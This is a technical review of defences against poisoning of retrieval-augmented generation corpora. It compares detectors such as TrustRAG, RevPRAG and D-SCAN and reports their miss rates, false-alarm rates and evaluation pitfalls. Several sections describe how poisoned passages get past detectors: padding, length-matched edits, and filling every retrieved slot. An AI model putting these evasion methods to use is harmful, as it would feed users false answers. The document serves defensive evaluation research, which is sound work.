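At its own threshold, the network missed at least 96% of the poison after every change that involved padding. The other two measures separate cases that this figure makes look alike:

| Change to the medical poison | AUROC | Miss rate at own threshold | Miss rate at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded with made-up words | 0.999 | 96.8% | 0.0% |
| Padded with shuffled words | 0.953 | 98.6% | 32.1% |
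| Padded with clean prose | 0.880 | 98.3% | 57.0% |
| Padded, and question deleted | 0.503 | 100% | 95.7% |

(The 95.7% is from the run with three seeds, where the AUROC was 0.483.)

With made-up words, the network still separated poisoned from clean passages almost perfectly, but the threshold was too high. A lower one would have caught all of the poison. In the last row, the scores no longer contain any useful information, so no threshold would help. A detector that scored passages at random would have an AUROC of 0.5 and would miss 95% of the poison at an FPR of 5%, which is about what the network did. Kumar and Sahaym call the first failure calibration collapse and the second signal collapse. They put the boundary at a fall of 0.05 in AUROC, which they acknowledge is a convention.

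The attack in the last row is a poor one, however, because after both changes the retriever returned only 18% of the poisoned passages for their questions, compared with 96% of those padded with shuffled words. An attacker who wanted to get the most poisoned passages into the prompt would use the padding alone.

Attackers can remove the signal more easily by editing a real passage so that only the key fact changes. On NQ, length-matched passages of this kind lowered the network's AUROC to 0.518 and raised its miss rate to 94.8%, and the retriever still returned 86% of them. They are harder to detect than padded passages because almost all of their text is genuine.

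Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for gaps in the retrieval scores of a set of passages. Its AUROC on HotpotQA fell from 0.999 with one poisoned passage per question to 0.46, slightly below chance, with five. Even with the threshold loosened to a nominal FPR of 20%, none of their six detectors stopped more than four of the 96 successful attacks.

One of the six, which uses the lowest retrieval score in the set, had an AUROC of 0.000 with five poisoned passages, meaning that every poisoned set looked less suspicious than every clean one. Reversing the rule would have separated the two perfectly. Dahal and Xiong left it as it was, because choosing its direction after seeing the attack would have meant tuning the detector on the test data.

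### An attempted repair

Moving the threshold only partly fixed the detector on passages padded with clean prose. Kumar and Sahaym replaced the cost-based threshold with one based on the scores of clean passages from held-out questions. The miss rate fell from 98.3% to 75.0%, and the FPR rose by 1.47 percentage points.

That is a real improvement with little downside, but the filter still misses three quarters of the poison, which makes it a weak defence. The repair fell short because the ranking had also deteriorated. In the matched comparison with clean prose as the filler, even a threshold with an FPR of 5% would have missed 57% of the poison. The failure in this case therefore comes partly from a bad threshold and partly from a weaker signal. On the medical passages with both cues removed, the same repair lowered the miss rate by only 2.9 points.

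Retraining without the length input helped more than moving the threshold did. On the same clean-prose passages, it reduced the miss rate from 98.6% to 20.4%, at an FPR of 0.7%. But Kumar and Sahaym knew which input to remove because they had created the length difference and then taken it away, whereas an operator facing an unknown attacker wouldn't know.

### When every threshold gives the same answer

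The standard version of the poison, by contrast, is so easy to detect that the threshold hardly matters. Kumar and Sahaym compared three rules for the same network. The first blocks any passage that scores at least 0.5, the second uses the cost-based threshold, and the third adjusts that threshold based on the past record of the passage's source. In 12 of the 26 combinations of corpus, attack and poison version they tested, all three rules made the same decision on every passage.

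In two of those 12, a miss and a false alarm were weighted equally, so the first two rules were the same by construction. The other ten are more informative. For PoisonedRAG on the medical corpus, none of the 2,000 scored candidates fell between the first two thresholds. The network gave poisoned passages scores near 1 and clean passages scores near 0, so any threshold in the wide gap between them has the same effect. A new threshold rule tested on this poison would give perfect results, but so would a threshold of 0.5.

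The rules can agree and still be wrong. In one of the 12 combinations, the medical poison with both cues removed, all three rules agreed because nearly every score was close to zero and they let everything through.

The choice of rule mattered where scores fell in between. On the padded legal passages, the cost-based threshold lowered the miss rate from 6.3% to 3.6% but raised the FPR from 4.1% to 8.1%. Under the costs Kumar and Sahaym assumed, this reduced the total harm per 1,000 questions by more than a third. An operator who gave more weight to lost clean passages could reasonably prefer the original threshold.

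### Thresholds set on clean passages

RAGuard, DRS and the perplexity filter don't estimate probabilities, so they can't use a cost rule directly. They get their thresholds from clean data. The evaluator runs questions from outside the test set, scores the clean passages that the retriever returns, and sets the threshold at a high percentile of their scores. With the 99th percentile, about 1% of new clean passages should exceed it. The method needs no examples of poison, which is a big advantage, since nobody knows what the next attack will look like. But without those examples, the threshold controls only the FPR, and the miss rate depends on the attacker's text.

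Even the FPR is poorly controlled when the clean sample is small. Kumar and Sahaym set the thresholds for RAGuard and the perplexity filter on the passages retrieved for 20 questions, at most 200 passages. The 99th percentile of 200 scores is the second-highest score, so a single unusual abstract can change it a lot. If the 200 passages were independent draws, the true FPR would lie between about 0.1% and 2.8% in 95% of cases. Passages retrieved for the same question tend to be related, which makes the real range wider. Rerunning the experiment with other random seeds doesn't reveal this uncertainty, because every run sets the thresholds on the same 20 questions.

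Dahal and Xiong used 500 held-out questions for the same purpose and checked the result on another 200. On HotpotQA, the score-gap detector, set to 1%, wrongly flagged between 0.5% and 1.0% of the clean sets, or one to two sets out of 200. The corresponding range for 500 independent draws is about 0.3% to 2.0%. To get within a fifth of the intended 1%, an evaluator would need roughly 10,000 clean examples. A working RAG system retrieves that many passages in 2,000 questions.

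The harder requirement is that the sample is clean. If an attacker has already added passages to the corpus, some may end up in the calibration data. In a sample of 200 passages, two poisoned ones with the highest scores would be enough to set the threshold at the level of the poison, and similar poisoned passages would then have a good chance of getting through. Kumar and Sahaym assume that the sample is clean. In most evaluations, evaluators can safely assume this because they inserted the poison themselves, but an operator can't.

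Because realised FPRs differ so much between filters, comparing each filter at its own threshold can put them in the wrong order. These are results for PoisonedRAG's passages on NQ, with the question included:

| Filter | Miss rate at own threshold | FPR at own threshold | Miss rate at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRS | 85.4% | 15.4% | 97.0% |
| Perplexity (GPT-2) | 100% | 0.5% | 80.9% |

Both DRS and the perplexity filter do poorly, but the perplexity filter does better at the same FPR. DRS catches 15% of the poison at its own threshold, while the perplexity filter catches none, but DRS also flags 15% of the clean passages, so it does no better than removing passages at random. TrustRAG's first stage and RAGDefender can't be compared at the same FPR because they only keep or remove passages and give no score to set a threshold on. For the same reason, these results can't show whether TrustRAG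 failed on padded passages because its threshold was bad or because the signal was lost.

### How many flagged passages are really poisoned

An FPR of 5% sounds low, but what it means in use depends on how common poison is. Suppose a detector catches 95% of poisoned passages and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and consider 100,000 passages:

| | Half are poisoned | One in a thousand is poisoned |
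|---|---|---|
| Poisoned passages | 50,000 | 100 |
| Clean passages | 50,000 | 99,900 |
| Poisoned passages flagged | 47,500 | 95 |
| Clean passages flagged | 2,500 | 4,995 |
| Share of flagged passages that are poisoned | 95% | 1.9% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but 98 of every 100 alarms in the second are false because there are far more clean passages to misclassify. Computer security researchers have long known about this problem. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument that a network intrusion detector needs a very low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Erbacher adds that there is still no clear understanding of how low the false-alarm rate has to be.

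The first column is close to the conditions of most tests. Kumar and Sahaym attacked every test question in their experiments, so between 9% and 75% of the passages that reached the detector were poisoned. In a real system, perhaps one question in a thousand is a target. Even if half of the passages retrieved for that question are poisoned, only one in 2,000 of all retrieved passages is poisoned.

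The FPR would have to be about 0.1% for half of the alarms in the second column to be genuine, and few evaluations could demonstrate a rate that low. A detector with no false alarms among 200 clean passages may still have an FPR of 1.5%, and an evaluator would need more than 3,000 clean passages without a false alarm to support a claim of 0.1%. The network's "0.0%" on the medical corpus therefore doesn't rule out that nearly all of its alarms would be false in ordinary use.

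The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person has to investigate each one, a detector whose alarms are false 98% of the time is useless, and staff will soon ignore it. If the system refuses to answer whenever it flags something, users will lose many good answers. But if a filter silently drops one passage in twenty and the others still contain the answer, the loss may be small. Accuracy on clean questions measures that loss better than the share of false alarms.

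The same arithmetic applies to detectors for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in a text. *PromptShield* (2025) tested the popular detector PromptGuard at its default threshold. PromptGuard caught 22.8% of attacks and wrongly blocked about 3% of harmless inputs, a rate the paper considers too high for practical use. If one input in a thousand were an attack, fewer than 1% of the inputs PromptGuard blocked would be attacks.

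Readers can do this calculation for a RAG defence only if its evaluation reports the FPR at the threshold the defence actually uses. Of the 21 evaluations in Kumar and Sahaym's survey, eight report this rate, RAGDefender's gives a partial figure for NQ, and 12 don't report it. Of those 12, ten omit the rate, the evaluation of DRS gives only the rate DRS was designed to have, and the measure doesn't apply to RobustRAG, which combines answers instead of flagging passages. Excluding RobustRAG, 11 of 20 evaluations don't report the rate.

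## Aligned RAG Evaluation: four answers for every question

Evaluations usually report the ASR on the same questions with and without a defence. The two rates can be equal even if many answers changed. For example, a defence that stops the attack on 20 questions but causes the target answer on 20 others leaves the ASR unchanged.

In their October 2026 preprint, Dahal and Xiong propose Aligned RAG Evaluation, a protocol that keeps the answers paired by question. The system answers each question four times, from clean and poisoned passages, each with and without the defence. The evaluator saves all four answers and labels whether each one gives the target answer. Most evaluations that report both ASR and clean accuracy already generate these answers, so the main extra work is storing and comparing them question by question.

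Aligned RAG Evaluation applies its protocol to PoisonedRAG and three defences, with Llama-3-8B as the answering model. The first defence, KeywordAgg, is the paper's adaptation of RobustRAG's keyword vote, and the second is an adapted version of TrustRAG. The third is a prompt-only control that tells the model to reason about which passages to trust.

### Prevented and introduced target answers

A defence prevents a target answer if the system gives that answer from the poisoned passages without the defence but not with it. It introduces a target answer if the system gives it only with the defence. In the lighthouse example, a filter might discard the clean passage that gives 1874 and keep the poisoned one that gives 1912. A system that answered 1874 without the filter would then answer 1912.

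Each of the 100 HotpotQA questions had one poisoned passage. Without a defence, 60 answers contained the target, according to a string match.

| Defence | Target in both answers | Prevented | Introduced | Target in neither | Total with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeywordAgg | 45 | 15 | 15 | 25 | 60 |
| Prompt only | 53 | 7 | 19 | 21 | 72 |
| TrustRAG | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

Let P be the share of questions with a prevented target answer and J the share with an introduced one. The net reduction is

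N = P − J

which is the ordinary fall in ASR. For TrustRAG, N is 20 − 20 = 0 percentage points. KeywordAgg also has an N of 0, but it changed 30 labels instead of 40. The prompt-only control made things worse, with an N of −12.

The first stage of *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) could do little against a single poisoned passage. It is designed to leave such a passage in place, because removing a cluster that mixes it with clean passages would discard those too. The second stage then has to resolve the conflict between them. In the paper's own HotpotQA test with one poisoned passage, the first stage still discarded about a fifth of the clean passages, which is one way a defence could introduce target answers.

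The tie between 20 prevented and 20 introduced target answers results partly from the set-up. In the main experiment, the retriever encoded up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each clean passage but up to 512 of each poisoned one. Dahal and Xiong repeated the test with a limit of 512 for both. TrustRAG then prevented 21 target answers with either scoring method, and introduced 10 with dot-product scores and 12 with cosine scores. N was therefore 11 and 9, compared with 0 in the main experiment.

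Some answers may also change for reasons unrelated to the defence. If the answering model samples its words at random, two undefended runs can differ, and comparing them would also show "prevented" and "introduced" answers. A second undefended run would give a baseline for both counts.

Evaluators can't observe introduced answers if they test a defence only on questions where the attack succeeded without one. *InceptionRAG* (2026) reports a bypass rate calculated this way to save computation. By that measure, the prompt-only control in the table would have a bypass rate of 53/60, or 88%, and would appear to help slightly. But across all 100 questions, it raised the number of target answers from 60 to 72.

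### When the clean answers change too

The other two answers come from clean passages, one with the defence and one without. Dahal and Xiong define H as the rate of target answers on clean passages with the defence minus the rate without it. A positive H means that the defence increases the rate of target answers even when nobody has attacked the corpus.

On HotpotQA, 17 answers contained the attacker's target even with clean passages and no defence. The wording of the questions may be partly responsible. A correct answer to a question about which of two magazines came first can easily name both, including the one the attacker chose. The removal tests show that 14 of the 60 apparent successes with poison came from these questions. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by dropping such questions before the test, while the four-answer protocol keeps and counts them.

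One could combine both changes in a single contrast,

N + H = (poisoned rate − clean rate, undefended) − (poisoned rate − clean rate, defended)

It measures how much less the poison changes the answers when the defence is on. For TrustRAG, this is (60 − 17) − (60 − 29) = 43 − 31 = 12.

| Defence | Clean target answers, without → with | N | H | N + H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeywordAgg | 17 → 7 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
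| Prompt only | 17 → 4 | −12 | −13 | −25 |
| TrustRAG | 17 → 29 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

TrustRAG's contrast of 12 comes entirely from additional target answers on clean passages, so it does not reflect protection. KeywordAgg has the same N and gives fewer target answers on clean passages, yet its contrast is 22 points lower.

A hypothetical perfect defence that never gave the target answer would have N = 60 and H = −17, for a contrast of 43. One that always gave the target answer would have N = −40 and H = 83, which also adds up to 43. The contrast correctly measures how much the poison matters under each defence, but it can't rank defences by safety, so N and H have to be reported separately.

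With five poisoned passages per question, TrustRAG's result no longer depends on this distinction. The target appeared in 96 answers without the defence and 32 with it, so N was 64 points, with a 95% interval of 55 to 73. The first stage now had several similar passages to detect. KeywordAgg reduced the count only from 96 to 91, as expected when every passage in the vote is poisoned.

### Mentioning the target or endorsing it

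All these counts come from string matching, which counts a target answer even when the system's answer rejects it. This matters most for TrustRAG. In their final-answer prompt, Zhou and colleagues tell the model that the retrieved information may be untrustworthy and instruct it to weigh that information against its own knowledge, so a good answer may mention the false claim in order to reject it. TrustRAG's answers were also long, with a median of 170.5 words on a separate set of clean questions, which leaves room for such a mention.

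Dahal and Xiong therefore had GPT-4o-mini label each answer as endorsing the target, not endorsing it, or uncertain. The prompt gave this LLM judge the question, the target, the accepted right answers and the system's answer, but did not name the defence or state whether the passages were poisoned. The table gives the number of target answers per 100 HotpotQA questions, with the number labelled uncertain in brackets.

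| Defence | One passage, string match | One passage, judge | Five passages, string match | Five passages, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 (9) | 96 | 77 (10) |
| KeywordAgg | 60 | 34 (13) | 91 | 58 (17) |
| Prompt only | 72 | 61 (10) | 94 | 76 (19) |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 (10) | 32 | 9 (6) |

With one poisoned passage, TrustRAG scores level with no defence under string matching, but according to the judge it cut target answers by about two thirds. TrustRAG would still have fewer, 21 against 35, even if all ten of its uncertain answers were endorsements and none of the undefended system's were. KeywordAgg and no defence can't be ranked, because their possible counts overlap, at 34 to 47 and 35 to 44 respectively.

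The prompt-only control did worse than no defence under both scoring rules. The gap was wider by the judge's labels (61 with the prompt, 35 without) than by string match. On NQ, the judge counted 55 endorsements with the prompt and 42 without it. Telling a model to think about which passages to trust can evidently make an attack more effective, so a defence that includes such a prompt should be compared with the prompt alone.

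A manual review of the 40 HotpotQA questions on which TrustRAG had changed the string label confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. TrustRAG had a net benefit of ten questions among these 40, whereas by string matching there was none. The six confirmed introductions are still a real harm, since the undefended system had not given the target answer to those questions.

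The judge's labels imply a larger benefit, with endorsements falling from 35 to 11. The extra reduction could come from the 40 questions where both answers contained the target. If the undefended answer asserts the target and TrustRAG's answer mentions it only to reject it, string matching records no change, so the review of changed labels would have left the question out.

TrustRAG's own evaluation seems to have the same problem. For an undefended Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, Zhou and colleagues report an accuracy of 27% and an ASR of 81%. These add up to 108%, so unless one figure is a misprint, at least 8% of answers counted as both correct and successfully attacked. That can happen when scoring is based only on whether names or dates appear in the text.

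An LLM judge doesn't automatically solve this. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) reports the same pattern of results with exact matching and with an LLM judge, but its judge applied much the same rule as the string match, counting an attack as successful if the response included the attacker's answer. Comparing the two methods can reveal responses that mention the attacker's answer but reject it only if the judge labels whether each response endorses that answer.

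### How far to trust the judge

In an audit, people labelled 100 of the saved answers without knowing the model, the defence or the judge's label. For target endorsement, the judge's label matched the human label on 64 of the 95 answers with a defined target, differed on five and was uncertain on 26.

Agreement is therefore 67% if uncertain labels count as errors and 93% if they are left out. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 for the definite yes-or-no labels. These labels seem reliable enough to compare systems with very different results, such as TrustRAG and the undefended system, but would be a poor basis for ranking defences that differ by a few answers.

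The audit deliberately included many difficult cases, such as answers whose labels had changed, TrustRAG's answers and answers the judge had found uncertain, so agreement would probably be higher on a random sample. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes a similar check on 300 answers, 100 from each of three datasets, in which a judge with only two possible labels matched the majority of three annotators on 285. Those annotators and the judge also had the system's answer from before the attack, which makes a change of answer easier to recognise. The two checks therefore don't show which judge is better.

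The audit's human labels can also be used to check the judge on other questions. The judge's labels matched 67 of 71 definite human labels on whether the system had declined to answer, but only 50 of 68 on whether the answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.40 for correctness. This is a serious weakness, because an operator needs to know how accurate the system is without an attack as well as how well the defence resists one.

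### TrustRAG's clean accuracy is still unknown

A fall in endorsements doesn't show that the user got a right answer, because the system may have refused or given an answer too vague to classify. The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports an extreme case. Every version of the defence that checked the answer against its cited evidence achieved its low ASR by refusing 69% to 80% of poisoned questions, and accuracy on clean questions fell by up to 74 points.

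To measure how much their defences harm answers when there is no poison, Dahal and Xiong ran them on 200 other, unpoisoned questions per dataset. The judge marked the correctness of 147 of TrustRAG's 200 HotpotQA answers and 139 of its 200 NQ answers as uncertain.

| System on clean HotpotQA | Correct | Incorrect | Uncertain | Possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87 | 33 | 80 | 44% to 84% |
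| TrustRAG | 29 | 24 | 147 | 15% to 88% |

The last column shows the results if every uncertain answer is wrong and if every one is right. TrustRAG could be much better or much worse than no defence. Counting only the definite labels gives 55% for TrustRAG and 73% for no defence, but those percentages leave out different questions. Of the 87 questions that the undefended system answered correctly, TrustRAG's answers were marked correct for 20, incorrect for five and uncertain for 62.

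Exact matching doesn't help, because a correct 170-word explanation never matches a two-word reference answer. Searching the explanation for the reference answer would again confuse mentioning an answer with endorsing it. A better test might have the model reduce its explanation to a short final answer, or have people label the uncertain cases. With 147 answers for HotpotQA, labelling would take a few hours.

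Other evaluations don't settle the question either. Zhang and colleagues reported a 38-point loss on HotpotQA in a system using GPT-4o-mini, while Zhou and colleagues reported a three-point gain, from 71% to 74%, on clean HotpotQA passages with Llama-3.1-8B. The two evaluations used different answering models, prompts and question sets, and no published work isolates which of these explains the gap.

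### More poison, fewer alarms

The six detectors that Dahal and Xiong tested make the system abstain if the set of retrieved passages looks suspicious. Three treat the passages as a network and measure how they are connected. The other three use the lowest retrieval score in the set, the gap between scores, and the spread of the scores.

With thresholds set for a nominal false positive rate of 1%, only the gap and dispersion detectors caught a useful share of the attacks, and only when there was one poisoned passage. The rates in this table are shares of the answers that contained the target.

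| Dataset | Poisoned passages per question | Caught by score gap | Caught by dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 59 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 0 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| NQ | 1 | 32 of 64 | 36 of 64 |
| NQ | 5 | 1 of 92 | 1 of 92 |

A stronger attack was thus much harder to detect. Some invented retrieval scores illustrate why, assuming the gap is the largest drop in score between neighbouring passages in the ranking. The gap detector's threshold on HotpotQA was about 0.43.

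| Retrieved set | Scores | Gap | Standard deviation | Flagged by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five clean | 1.42, 1.35, 1.31, 1.28, 1.26 | 0.07 | 0.06 | No |
| One poisoned, four clean | 1.98, 1.42, 1.35, 1.31, 1.28 | 0.56 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Five poisoned | 1.98, 1.96, 1.93, 1.91, 1.90 | 0.03 | 0.03 | No |

A poisoned passage tailored to the question scores far above the clean ones, which creates the gap. When poisoned passages fill all five places, the scores are close together again, as in an ordinary set, but higher. On HotpotQA, all 100 sets were entirely poisoned at a budget of five.

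In this example, the gap would remain large with two, three or four poisoned passages, because at least one clean passage would still rank below them. A detector that measured only the drop from first to second place would fail with two poisoned passages. The reported tests used budgets of one and five poisoned passages, so they don't show at what budget between those the detectors stop working. Tests with two, three and four would show this.

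An operator could also score more passages than the model receives. If the sixth passage in the last row were clean and scored 1.42, the drop from fifth to sixth place would be 0.48, enough to raise an alarm. To avoid this, the attacker would have to insert enough passages to fill every place the detector examines.

Different token limits for clean and poisoned passages might have created the gap artificially. Two repeats used equal limits, one with dot-product scores and the other with cosine scores. With one poisoned passage, the gap detector caught 65 of 66 attacks using dot-product scores and 61 of 63 using cosine scores. With five poisoned passages, it caught none of 95 and none of 97, respectively. Neither the unequal limits nor the lengths of the embeddings can therefore explain why the detector failed with five.

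With Mistral-7B as the answering model, the score-gap detector caught 78 of 80 successful attacks on HotpotQA when the attack used one passage and 0 of 100 when it used five. On NQ, it caught 38 of 72 with one passage and 1 of 98 with five. The detector flagged exactly the same sets of passages as before, because it never uses the answering model and the questions, retrieved passages and thresholds were unchanged. Only the list of successful attacks was new, so this repeat is less independent than it appears. It does show that the missed sets also mislead another model. Because all 100 five-passage attacks on HotpotQA succeeded, it also shows that the detector flagged none of those 100 sets.

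A different experiment provides stronger evidence that the problem is general. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2026) inserted three poisoned passages for each NQ question. All three reached the top five in 53% of cases, giving the attacker a majority of the top five even though poisoned passages made up a tiny share of the corpus. Adapted versions of RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, which rely on agreement between passages, had an ASR of 23% when one poisoned passage reached the top five, 52% with two and 59% with three.

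Li and colleagues propose a filter, CoordGuard, that looks for this agreement instead. It removes a group of passages that resemble both each other and the question. In its strictest mode, it lowered the ASR from 58% to 17% on questions for which the retriever returned at least one poisoned passage, but accuracy on clean passages fell from 33% to 19%. It removes nothing if no two passages form a group, so it offers little protection against a lone poisoned passage.

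*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports the same limitation for TRACE, a detector that looks for a target answer repeated across passages. With five retrieved passages, TRACE became less reliable as fewer of them were poisoned. It is therefore weaker at small poisoning budgets, while the score-gap detector is weaker at large ones. An operator might run one detector of each kind, but would get most of the false alarms from both and would need to test the pair at intermediate budgets.

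### What happens when the poisoned passages are removed

A model that gives the target answer from a poisoned set may have given it without the poison. For each such answer, Dahal and Xiong removed all the poisoned passages and had the model answer again. They then repeated this with each poisoned passage in turn as the only one kept.

On NQ with five passages, the answers to 90 questions contained the target with poisoned retrieval but not with clean retrieval. In 87 of these, the target disappeared when the poisoned passages were removed, which is good evidence that the poison caused it. In 91 of all 92 answers that contained the target, at least one poisoned passage could produce it alone. On HotpotQA, this was true of all 96 answers that contained the target.

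These results suggest that the passages rarely need to support each other, but they don't mean that inserting one would be as effective as inserting five. With a budget of five, the HotpotQA sets contained no clean passages, so the model that received one poisoned passage had no other evidence. When a single poisoned passage was mixed with retrieved clean ones, only 60 answers contained the target. The other four passages seem to help mainly by displacing clean ones, as in Zou and colleagues' tests.

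The same removal method can identify attacks that do need a combination of passages. In the paper's "split-knowledge" attack, the poisoned passage is meant to mislead only together with a genuine one. Among 311 HotpotQA candidates, 27 answers contained the target, but only seven needed both passages. Llama-3.1-70B produced 18 target answers, none of which needed both. The attack is therefore weak but still useful for testing defences. TrustRAG stopped six of the seven combined cases but, by string match, introduced 20 other target answers and raised the total from 27 to 37.

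### Shared passages and adapted defences

Each PoisonedRAG result comes from only 100 questions, which share injected passages in groups of ten, so their outcomes aren't fully independent. Dahal and Xiong rightly resampled whole groups when they calculated intervals for the differences between defences, but ten groups give only a rough idea of how much the results would vary with new questions.

The versions of TrustRAG and RobustRAG are adaptations that share a common interface, and small details of such code can change a result substantially. An early version of the program saved only the first line of KeywordAgg's final response, so the ASR on HotpotQA appeared to be 23% with one poisoned passage and 26% with five. The full responses, recovered from the raw logs, gave 60% and 91%, which showed that the defence was far less effective than it had seemed. Without the saved outputs, correcting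 the result would have required running the experiment again.

The comparison of defences also used only one answering model, Llama-3-8B. The Mistral-7B repeat covered the attack and the detectors, and the Llama-3.1-70B runs covered only the attack. A larger model might know more of the answers, which would help TrustRAG's second stage, or it might respond differently to the prompt-only control. The judge's ranking of the three defences therefore applies to these adaptations with Llama-3-8B and might change with another model.

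## Detectors that read the language model: does a result carry over to another model?

Some detectors measure what happens inside the answering model as it processes the retrieved text. The model is therefore part of the detector, so an operator who switches to a newer answering model also changes the detector.

RevPRAG and D-SCAN both need access to the language model's internals. RevPRAG uses activations, the numbers that the model computes in each of its layers. D-SCAN uses attention weights, which determine how strongly the model uses each part of its input when it produces the next word. An operator who can reach a model only through a provider's interface can't run either detector, though the provider could.

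### How RevPRAG is trained

In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2025) classify answers, whereas most filters classify passages. In the preprint *Knowledge Database or Poison Base?* (2024), they assume that poisoned text contradicts what the model learned in training and that this conflict leaves a trace in the activations.

They took 3,000 questions from each of NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, and attacked half of them. For every question, they recorded the activations in all layers at the last token of the prompt, just before the model started to answer. They classed an answer as poisoned if it gave the attacker's target.

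A second, much smaller network then learns to turn these activations into points, so that answers of the same class lie close together. It trains on triplets: an anchor, another example of the same class and an example of the other class. The usual loss for such a triplet is

max(0, *d*(anchor, same class) − *d*(anchor, other class) + margin)

where *d* is the distance between two points. With a margin of 1 and distances of 0.4 and 0.9, the loss is 0.5, and training pushes the points until the other class is at least 1 further away. To judge a new answer, the detector uses a "support set" of labelled examples for comparison. Tan and colleagues used 70% of the data for training, 10% as the support set and 20% for testing, or about 600 answers per dataset.

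### RevPRAG's results by dataset and model

These are the shares of poisoned answers that RevPRAG detected and its FPR on clean answers, with the detector trained for each answering model:

| Answering model | HotpotQA, detected | HotpotQA, FPR | MS MARCO, detected | MS MARCO, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 97.2% | 1.6% | 98.8% | 0.7% |
| Llama2-7B | 98.5% | 6.1% | 98.9% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.7% | 2.2% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
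| Llama3-8B | 97.3% | 1.7% | 97.8% | 1.1% |

On NQ with Llama3-8B, the detector had a detection rate of 98.6% and a false positive rate of 0.9%. With Llama2-13B, the fifth model, its false positive rate was 2.5% on MS MARCO and 7.0% on HotpotQA.

Tan and colleagues describe the FPR as close to 1% in nearly all cases, which understates the rate for the two Llama2 models. With about 300 clean test answers, the 95% interval is roughly 0.3% to 3% for a measured rate of 1%, and 5% to 10% for a rate of 7%. These intervals don't overlap, so the difference between models is real. An operator would notice it, because at 7% the system would raise a false alarm on about one clean answer in fourteen.

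Other changes had little effect on RevPRAG's detection rate, which stayed between 96% and 100% with one to five poisoned passages among the five retrieved, three ways of writing the poison, and four retrievers. The score-gap detector, by contrast, failed completely on HotpotQA when poisoned passages filled all five places. RevPRAG also did well on open-ended questions, such as how to make a relationship last, and when GPT-4o had added spelling and grammar mistakes to half of the clean texts.

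One of the two classes contains correct answers and the other contains successful attacks, but a deployed model also makes ordinary mistakes. Tan and colleagues built separate training and test data for telling those mistakes from poisoned answers, and report a clear separation. An operator, however, would need one detector that handles all three kinds of answer.

It is also uncertain how much the activations contribute. One of the baselines in the paper is RoBERTa, a text classifier that judges the input and never sees the answering model's activations. These are the results with Llama3-8B:

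| Dataset | RevPRAG, detected | RevPRAG, FPR | RoBERTa, detected | RoBERTa, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 98.6% | 0.9% | 97.7% | 6.3% |
| HotpotQA | 97.3% | 1.7% | 95.6% | 1.8% |
| MS MARCO | 97.8% | 1.1% | 94.6% | 7.0% |

On HotpotQA, the gap in detection is about five answers out of 300. If a classifier can find the poison from the text alone, the text contains strong cues, and the activations may simply reflect them. RevPRAG's lower FPR on the other two datasets suggests that the activations add information there. Kumar and Sahaym could not determine whether RevPRAG's poison contained the target question, which could be an obvious textual cue.

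### D-SCAN and a word count

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, start from a different observation. When Llama-3.1-8B answered from poisoned passages, it assigned higher probabilities to its own words than when it answered from clean ones, so a detector that looks for an uncertain model would look in the wrong place. They also found that the model's attention gathered on the poisoned passages. (The filter in *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) relies on a similar pattern to remove individual passages.)

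D-SCAN measures this with a density for each passage *k*, which is the total attention on its words divided by its length. Dividing each density by the sum over all passages gives a share *w*ₖ, and the shares have an entropy:

*H* = −Σₖ *w*ₖ log *w*ₖ

If five passages have equal shares, the entropy is 1.61. If two have 35% each and the other three have 10% each, it falls to 1.43. D-SCAN feeds this entropy and several related measures, for both passages and single tokens, into a linear classifier.

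In the tests, each clean set had five Wikipedia passages, and each poisoned set had two of the five replaced with PoisonedRAG text. 2Wiki and MuSiQue, like HotpotQA, are datasets of questions that need several facts to answer.

| Dataset | D-SCAN, AUROC | D-SCAN, F1 | RevPRAG as Ren and colleagues ran it, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki | 0.934 | 0.858 | 0.753 |
| HotpotQA | 0.833 | 0.778 | 0.713 |
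| MuSiQue | 0.906 | 0.836 | 0.741 |

D-SCAN's figures are based on ten sampled answers per question. With one answer, which is what a normal system would generate, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.88. D-SCAN also detected attacks that failed to change the answer, which is useful because even a failed attack means that someone has tampered with the corpus.

Ren and colleagues report no FPR, and it can't be recovered from F1 alone because different pairs of detection rate and FPR can give the same F1. In a balanced test, F1 equals 2*t* / (*t* + *f* + 1), where *t* is the detection rate and *f* the FPR. The F1 of 0.778 on HotpotQA fits a detector that catches 65% of attacks with an FPR of 2%, or one that catches 95% with an FPR of 49%. A detector that flagged every set would score 0.67.

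The poisoned passages in this test are also longer than the clean ones. Kumar and Sahaym found that they had 119 to 162 words, while every clean passage had exactly 100. Word count alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.999, higher than D-SCAN's on any dataset. Their figure is for single passages and D-SCAN's is for whole sets, but a rule that flags any set with a passage over 110 words would need no language model and would catch nearly every attack.

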